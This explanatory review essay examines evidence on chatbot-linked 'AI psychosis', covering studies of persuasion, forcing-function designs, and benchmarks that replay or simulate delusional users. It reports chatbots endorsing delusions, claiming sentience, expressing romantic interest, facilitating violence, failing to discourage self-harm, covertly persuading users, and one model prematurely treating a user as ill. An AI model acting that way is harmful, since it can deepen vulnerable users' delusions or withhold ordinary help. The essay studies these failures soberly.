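*Rethinking AI Psychosis* argues that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, there should be many more cases, given how many people use them. This is a good argument against a large effect, but it does little to rule out a small one. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year, and that chatbots add one more. In a country of 50 million, 500 more people would fall ill each year, but the total number of new cases would rise by only 4 percent.

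Other events can easily hide a change of that size. During the pandemic, hospital admissions for psychotic disorders in Ontario rose by 9 percent among adults and 66 percent among adolescents, according to *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on mental health and addictions-related visits*. National totals are therefore unlikely to settle whether chatbots cause delusions. Researchers would need to know how heavily people used chatbots before they became ill, and to compare them with similar people who used chatbots less.

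### Is it a new illness?

The term "AI psychosis" suggests that AI is the cause, which is one reason psychiatrists disagree about it. Au Yeung and colleagues set out the arguments for and against treating it as a distinct clinical entity. In favour, a recognised name might prompt doctors to ask about chatbots and would give researchers shared criteria for counting cases. They compare AI psychosis with gaming disorder, which became better known after it entered the diagnostic manuals. They also think part of the illness may be new, because people have long had delusions about technology, but earlier technology didn't help develop the content of those delusions.

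However, existing diagnoses may already cover these patients. One is acute and transient psychotic disorder, which comes on suddenly and usually passes within weeks. Doctors also routinely record the stresses that contributed to an episode, and chatbot use could be one of them. A label can also change the thing it describes, since people may start to interpret their experiences through a term they learned online or from a chatbot.

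Au Yeung and colleagues don't take a position. The case against a new diagnosis seems stronger for now, because nobody knows whether these patients need different treatment from others with psychosis, and doctors can ask about chatbot use without a new diagnosis.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* objects that the label "AI psychosis" groups illnesses by the theme of the delusions. A person with schizophrenia and a person with Alzheimer's disease may both believe that the neighbours are spying on them, but they need different care. The paper also compares "AI-induced psychosis" with "job loss psychosis", a term that would make one stressful event sound like the whole explanation.

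Nielsen and Osler think the usual focus on false beliefs misses a wider change, which they call existential drift. A person's sense of what is real depends partly on other people, who see the same world from a different position and sometimes disagree. A chatbot can feel like another person although it has no position of its own, and its constant agreement can make a private view of the world seem shared. Some users might notice they are growing apart from everyone else, while others might not, because the chatbot makes them feel understood. Nielsen and Osler describe these possibilities as speculative, and they don't regard all such drift as illness.

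The idea of existential drift fits Eugene Torres, who replaced one false belief with another but still relied on ChatGPT to determine what was real. But it is unclear what evidence would count against the idea, and nobody has yet proposed a way to measure drift.

### How far do most people's views move?

If chatbots could easily change anyone's beliefs, it would be more plausible that they make healthy people delusional. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested chatbots' influence in conditions close to everyday use. They built a chatbot and had registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

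For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one could be due to chance.

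The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject. But this low exposure explains only part of the difference. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for the users who never encountered the subject, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most opportunities received 2.4 times as many covert arguments as the third with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more.

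*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested something closer to a delusional spiral, because some of its chatbots had instructions to strengthen the views people already held. Those chatbots failed to do so, and conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days.

These results are reassuring about ordinary opinions, but they apply only partly to delusion. Velez's chatbot disagreed with people, whereas the chatbot in a delusional spiral agrees and elaborates. In conversations where basic income came up, Velez's chatbot devoted a median of only 54 words to it, while Allan Brooks discussed his theory for weeks. The 21-point shift after one open conversation suggests that views can move a long way when the chatbot stays on one subject.

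An average also reveals little about rare events. About 1,150 people in the covert group completed the final survey. If heavy chatbot use made one person in 10,000 delusional, a group of that size would probably contain no cases, and a single case would hardly change the average.

### Is delusion the far end of everyday surrender?

Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer unchecked is similar in some ways to someone in a delusional spiral. Both have lost an outside check on what they believe, and both are confident partly because the chatbot sounds confident. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusion over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. Compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people may come before the delusion. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) suggests that intensive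 chatbot use can resemble a behavioural addiction, which may then interact with a vulnerability to psychosis.

Some reported cases look even more like surrender. Au Yeung and colleagues describe users who gradually handed over decisions, moral reasoning and the direction of their daily lives to a chatbot. They did so willingly, unlike patients with classic delusions of control, who feel that an outside force is intruding on their minds.

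None of this shows that surrender leads to delusion. Almost everyone starts using chatbots for ordinary tasks, so almost every case of delusion will begin with ordinary use. The number of people who develop the same habits and stay well would be more informative, but Au Yeung's team notes that those figures don't exist.

Delusional spirals differ from cognitive surrender, which means thinking too little. Many people in spirals think intensely for weeks, often about an idea that was originally their own. A delusion is also much harder to correct than a wrong answer to a puzzle.

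Surrender may be better understood as one ingredient of some spirals than as an early stage of them. Brooks did much of the thinking about his theory himself but let the chatbot judge it. The Danish man let ChatGPT judge him when he asked it to assess his diary, and he felt that it knew him. Most people who hand over a judgement to a chatbot ask about something minor. They don't spend weeks on one gripping idea, and they may not be vulnerable to psychosis.

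The two explanations predict different things about what people were like before their spirals. If delusion is an extreme form of surrender, these people should already have been unusually ready to accept a chatbot's answers to everyday questions. Researchers could check this by comparing their earlier chat logs with those of equally heavy users who stayed well. If both groups had questioned the chatbot equally often, a habit of surrender would be a poor explanation for why only one became deluded.

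## What reduces uncritical reliance and delusional conversations?

People accept fewer wrong AI answers when they have to think before accepting one, although some designs that require this also make them reject more right answers. Chatbots differ widely in how they respond to delusions. When researchers replayed real conversations that had gone badly, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o, but some other recent models still endorsed them frequently. It is much less clear whether these designs or newer models have reduced harm, because most experiments on reasoning lasted one session and the delusion tests didn't involve live users.

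### Thinking before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts a quick judgement and makes people think about the problem before continuing. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the experiment that most later work on AI cites. It analysed the choices of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and decided which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

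Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had one of three "forcing" designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those with a forcing design. They found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent with a forcing design. People with no AI found it 49 percent of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

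Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. They chose the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with it and 56 percent without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent on the questions where the AI was right, apparently because people became warier of good advice too. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple delay.

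Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were also slightly less willing to use them often, but that difference could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. These people are already better at resisting bad advice, so forcing might widen the gap between them and everyone else.

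### Giving a reason

A newer experiment avoided the loss on good advice. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had university students write a short proposal for a data analysis, then gave them eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The other four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references or a data source unrelated to the question. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write down why.

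The comparison covered 129 students. Those who had to give reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions and 86 percent of the sound ones, while the rest accepted 65 percent and 81 percent. Sensitivity (*d*′), the signal detection measure of how well people tell sound suggestions from flawed ones, was about 1.3 in the group that had to give reasons and 0.5 in the other. That difference is close to the improvement that pay and feedback produced in Shaw and Nave's Study 3.

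However, many of the written reasons were superficial. Having to write a reason can slow students down, but some still didn't know enough to spot the flaws. The experiment also doesn't show whether students stay selective once the requirement ends, or whether they would paste in reasons from a chatbot if every assignment required them.

The wording of a question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't add to the mental load. But participants thought it was more helpful to consider what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Combining the two exercises may have been worse than using one. A company that chose between such designs based on users' preferences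 could therefore pick the less effective one.

### Hints and delayed help

A simpler change than the safeguards in the Turkish school trial is to withhold AI help until students have made their own attempt. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026) tested this and reports average scores out of 10 on a later test:

| Condition | Students | Later test score |
|---|---|---|
| AI help at once | 20 | 4.75 |
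| AI help after the student's own attempt | 15 | 5.67 |
| No AI help | 20 | 5.70 |

Students who got delayed help did as well as those without AI, but no better. The groups were small, and only 62 of the 97 students who took the first test came back for the second. The group with immediate help had also started out weaker, so the researchers had to select comparable students from it.

Guidance on how to use a chatbot may help people learn as well as prevent harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises a trial by Hou and colleagues in which 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. Those who used AI with a structured method for writing prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on an unassisted test than those who had only lecture slides. Students who used AI without the method gained almost nothing (0.09). The trial was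 small and the effect large, so the result needs replicating, but it is one of the few in which people learned more with AI than without it.

Teachers are already building AI tutors that withhold answers. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 19 classes with Socratic coaches that guide students' reasoning without giving the solution. It also covers classes whose tools explained course material or released worked answers after practice, so the improvement in learning can't be credited to withholding answers alone.

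### Showing doubt

Showing a chatbot's uncertainty might keep people checking answers that sound sure, but the results are inconsistent. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which highlighting uncertain words or removing direct answers reduced over-reliance. These designs often took users more time and didn't reliably improve appropriate reliance. A simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen could also be effective.

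*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more. Marking uncertainty on the relations between things in the answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, possibly because they treated the display as a substitute for checking. A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

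Links to sources carry a similar risk. They may help people spot a wrong answer, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can also raise trust when they only weakly support the claim. People who see a citation but don't open it can trust the answer more without having checked whether the source supports it.

The effects of explanations are also hard to predict. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected errors in a text. They followed fewer wrong suggestions when they got partial explanations, meant to make them work out the rest, than when they got none. Full explanations worked better still. Both tasks are easy to check once someone points to the error, and full explanations might help less where checking is hard.

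### Tools without outcome data

*PAUSE*, the self-reflection tool, asks people how they use AI for reasoning, creativity, learning and communication. It gives a separate result for each area and suggests changes suited to the person's work, such as writing first drafts without AI. The tool scores answers in the user's browser and stores nothing, which protects privacy but also means that ordinary use can't show whether anyone changes their habits. Its designer observes that awareness alone doesn't appear to protect people, so there is reason to doubt that a self-check would do much by itself.

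Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose showing people several AI agents that disagree, including one that plays devil's advocate, so that users have to judge between them. The proposal is theoretical, and they report no trial of it. They acknowledge that conflicting answers might confuse people rather than make them think. Users could also accept one confident agent's answer without weighing it against the others.

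### Replaying real conversations

The tests of chatbots and delusion ask a different question: given a user with a false belief, what will the chatbot write? For *DelusionEval*, Moore et al. selected 589 stretches of conversation from their 18 users' transcripts, each up to 20 messages long. A chatbot under test receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, scores the reply for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then discard the reply, return to the original transcript and repeat the process at the user's next message. The result for each behaviour is

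score = replies showing the behaviour ÷ all replies tested for it.

The table shows percentage scores for some of the newest models tested, GPT-4o, and the replies in the original transcripts. Lower is better in every row except the last.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 | GPT-4o | Original replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 1.2 | 12.3 | 32.1 | 62.3 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
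| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 13.9 | 27.3 | 50.2 | 66.2 | 45.4 | 81.1 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 21.1 | 31.1 | 59.2 | 71.9 | 50.0 | 90.8 |
| Facilitates violence | 0.7 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 14.9 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| Discourages self-harm | 70.0 | 47.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose stretches in which the original chatbot had clearly shown the behaviour. That choice also makes the last column a misleading baseline, since a second attempt will usually look milder if the first was picked for being bad. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o did much better when given the same messages again. The replay also leaves out any memory or hidden instructions the original chatbot had. The fairer measure of progress is the fall from 36.7 percent for the retested GPT-4o to 1.2 percent for GPT-5.4, which is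 still very large.

Progress was uneven. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, endorsed delusions 18.5 percent of the time. Larger models and those that reasoned longer weren't consistently better.

When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent, an increase that a test with only short conversations would have missed.

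The scoring is imperfect because GPT-5.1's labels agreed only moderately with human raters' labels (a kappa of 0.509), and GPT-5.1 comes from the same company as the model that scored best. The replay also differs from real use, because the chatbot receives a conversation that contains another chatbot's agreement as if it were its own. A chatbot that raised doubts at the start might have kept the conversation from reaching that point.

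### Simulated users

Other tests simulate the user. In Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech released in 2025, the model Kimi-K2 plays a curious, overeager "seeker" who eventually starts ranting about delusional beliefs, according to Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis*. Another model grades the chatbot's replies. Moore et al. report that every chatbot in the test reinforced delusions to some degree.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses scripts instead. Each of its 16 scenarios has 12 turns, in which a user moves from ordinary questions to early delusional ideas and then to fixed, grandiose beliefs. The test scores eight models on how far they confirm the delusion, whether they enable harm and whether they direct the user toward help. A script gives every model the same messages, but the simulated user can't react to what the chatbot writes.

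*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used those three scores. A model played each of 30 invented people, based on 40 reported cases, once with a delusion and once, as a control, with the same distress but no delusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion at least partly in fewer than 5 percent of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 percent, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61 percent.

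When users expressed thoughts of harm, some models directed them towards help much less often if they were also deluded. The small model OLMo-3-7B did so in 37.2 percent of its replies to users without delusions, but in only 8.3 percent of its replies to users with them. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the users' distress, the ratings were about equally high in both cases.

Asking the weaker models to assess distress before replying therefore didn't solve the problem. Instructing them to check for a delusion and then work out how to respond to it did reduce their confirmation of delusions. That instruction still has limits, because OLMo missed 80 percent of the delusional messages and another small model wrongly flagged 62 percent of the non-delusional ones.

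### How conversation history changes replies

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who came to believe over 116 turns with GPT-5 that reality was a computer simulation. The team then gave five other models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by a message such as one describing a plan to stop psychiatric medication. People rated the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as adding to the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as challenging it or suggesting outside help.

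| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full conversation, while replies from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer as the history grew. This seems to conflict with *DelusionEval*, in which more history made GPT-5.4 worse. One possible reason is that Lee's conversation is a single story that becomes more alarming with every turn, whereas 350 earlier messages from a real user may include a lot of harmless talk that hides the pattern. The models also differ, so a direct comparison would need to run both kinds of history through the same model.

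A chatbot that recognises a crisis doesn't always give the right advice. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month in which a stressed, isolated man gradually developed psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the possibility of a mental health problem on day 3 and told him to step away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days. GPT-5.1 Instant raised it on day 7 but never advised him to step away, and offered itself as a source of support. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never raised it. Each model had only one conversation, so another run might have gone differently.

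### Do simulated users resemble real ones?

The evidence that simulated users behave like real people is partial. In Aquilina's study, two clinically trained raters agreed well with the intended level of distress in the simulated messages (weighted kappa 0.81) but less well on whether a message was delusional (0.57). *AI Psychosis* (2026) built its simulated users from people's Reddit posts and checked that they copied each person's style. Neither check shows that a simulated user would react to a chatbot's replies as a person would.

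A test with one simulated conversation leaves out the weeks in which someone returns to an idea, loses sleep and sees less of other people. Simulated chats of 12 to 34 turns aren't unusually short, since Moore and colleagues report a median of 14 messages per conversation in the 19 users' real logs. But those users averaged about 250 conversations each.

Invented and real conversations give roughly similar results about which chatbots are riskier. Recent GPT and Claude models did best in both Nicholls's role-play and the replayed transcripts, while Grok and Gemini models did worse. The absolute rates are less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5 percent of replies to Aquilina's simulated users but endorsed them in 11.9 percent of replies to the real messages in *DelusionEval*. The two tests define the behaviour differently, and the real excerpts were chosen to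 be difficult, so the gap doesn't prove that simulated users are too easy. Still, a low score with simulated users is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

Testers also usually reach a model through a programming interface rather than the app people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 56 conversations of 20 turns and found that results differed between them, and also between tests of the "same" model at different times.

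### What companies changed

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. This was the first prominent correction, but it didn't solve the problem. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both had delusional conversations the following month. Nicholls and colleagues found that the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates that update, also validated most of Lee's delusions. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026.

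In August 2025 the company also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. That October it announced that it had worked with mental health clinicians to update ChatGPT's default model. It estimated that replies now fell short of its own standards 65 to 80 percent less often in several kinds of sensitive conversation. Outside tests support the direction of this claim. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o and referred users to outside help more appropriately, but it remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back. None of these tests measured whether fewer users became deluded.

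Companies also publish documents on how their chatbots should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI made human agency one of five values, alongside honesty, care, harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation, and a user's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what the user values. In everyday cognitive surrender, faithfulness may conflict with agency. For example, someone who asks for a finished essay has given a clear instruction, even if writing it themselves would have taught them more.

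Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses this more directly. It tells Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest, and counts reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a programmer who wants working code may not want to learn how to write it. The standard is sensible, but a chatbot often can't tell from a short request what someone would endorse. Both documents state aims, so their effect depends on training. The test scores are better evidence of that effect than the wording is.

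Some Claude models can also end a conversation, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so on the last day of Sterna's script. Sterna and colleagues point out that Anthropic introduced this ability to protect the model's welfare, not the user's.

### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's (SB 243) in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, including referral to crisis services. New York requires companions to tell users that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. California requires operators to disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled and, every three hours, to remind users they know are minors to take a break.

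These rules address suicide more directly than delusion. The reminders may do little about sycophancy, because Cheng and colleagues found that replies influenced people about as much when they thought an AI had written them as when they thought a person had. A reminder that the chatbot is an AI also doesn't contradict a user who believes the AI has become conscious. California operators must start filing annual reports on their crisis referrals in July 2027, which will show how often the procedures are used but not whether they work.

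### Is friction paternalistic?

Adults can decide for themselves whether to check an answer, and many have good reasons not to. A person who asks a reliable chatbot for a recipe gains little from having to justify accepting the answer. Refusals can also be insulting or harmful. Sterna and colleagues criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating the user as ill too early, when he had described only mild, odd experiences. A lonely person who is told to seek help and stop talking may turn to a chatbot that agrees with everything they say.

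Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports the view that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort would improve their decisions. Professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to accept it. People's preference for sycophantic replies also suggests that friction would be unpopular. If only one company adds friction, it could lose customers without changing how people think. But the experiments measured ratings, not whether people stopped using a product. To find out how many people would leave, a company would have to vary the friction in a real product.

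One reply is that the usual design already steers people toward accepting everything. Tao and colleagues note that commercial writing assistants typically return a long list of suggestions and offer to apply them all. Accepting the whole list takes one click, while choosing from it means deciding on each suggestion. Making selective acceptance just as easy would hardly be paternalistic. Users could also choose friction for themselves, for example by switching on a tutor mode for a subject they want to learn and leaving it off for chores, though the people who most need such a mode may be the least likely to switch it on.

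The argument from choice is weaker for delusions. Someone who asks whether a theory is real, as Brooks kept doing, is asking for an honest answer, and a chatbot that flatters them doesn't respect that request. A chatbot can also disagree without being cold. In Aquilina's tests, GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions about as rarely as Claude Haiku 4.5 but dismissed users' feelings less (0.38 against 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2), though raters often disagreed about what counted as dismissive. Nicholls and colleagues found that the safer models often drew on the existing relationship and took responsibility for earlier replies, so that a change of course would feel less like a betrayal. Simulated conversations can't show whether a real user in Lee's position would stay and listen.
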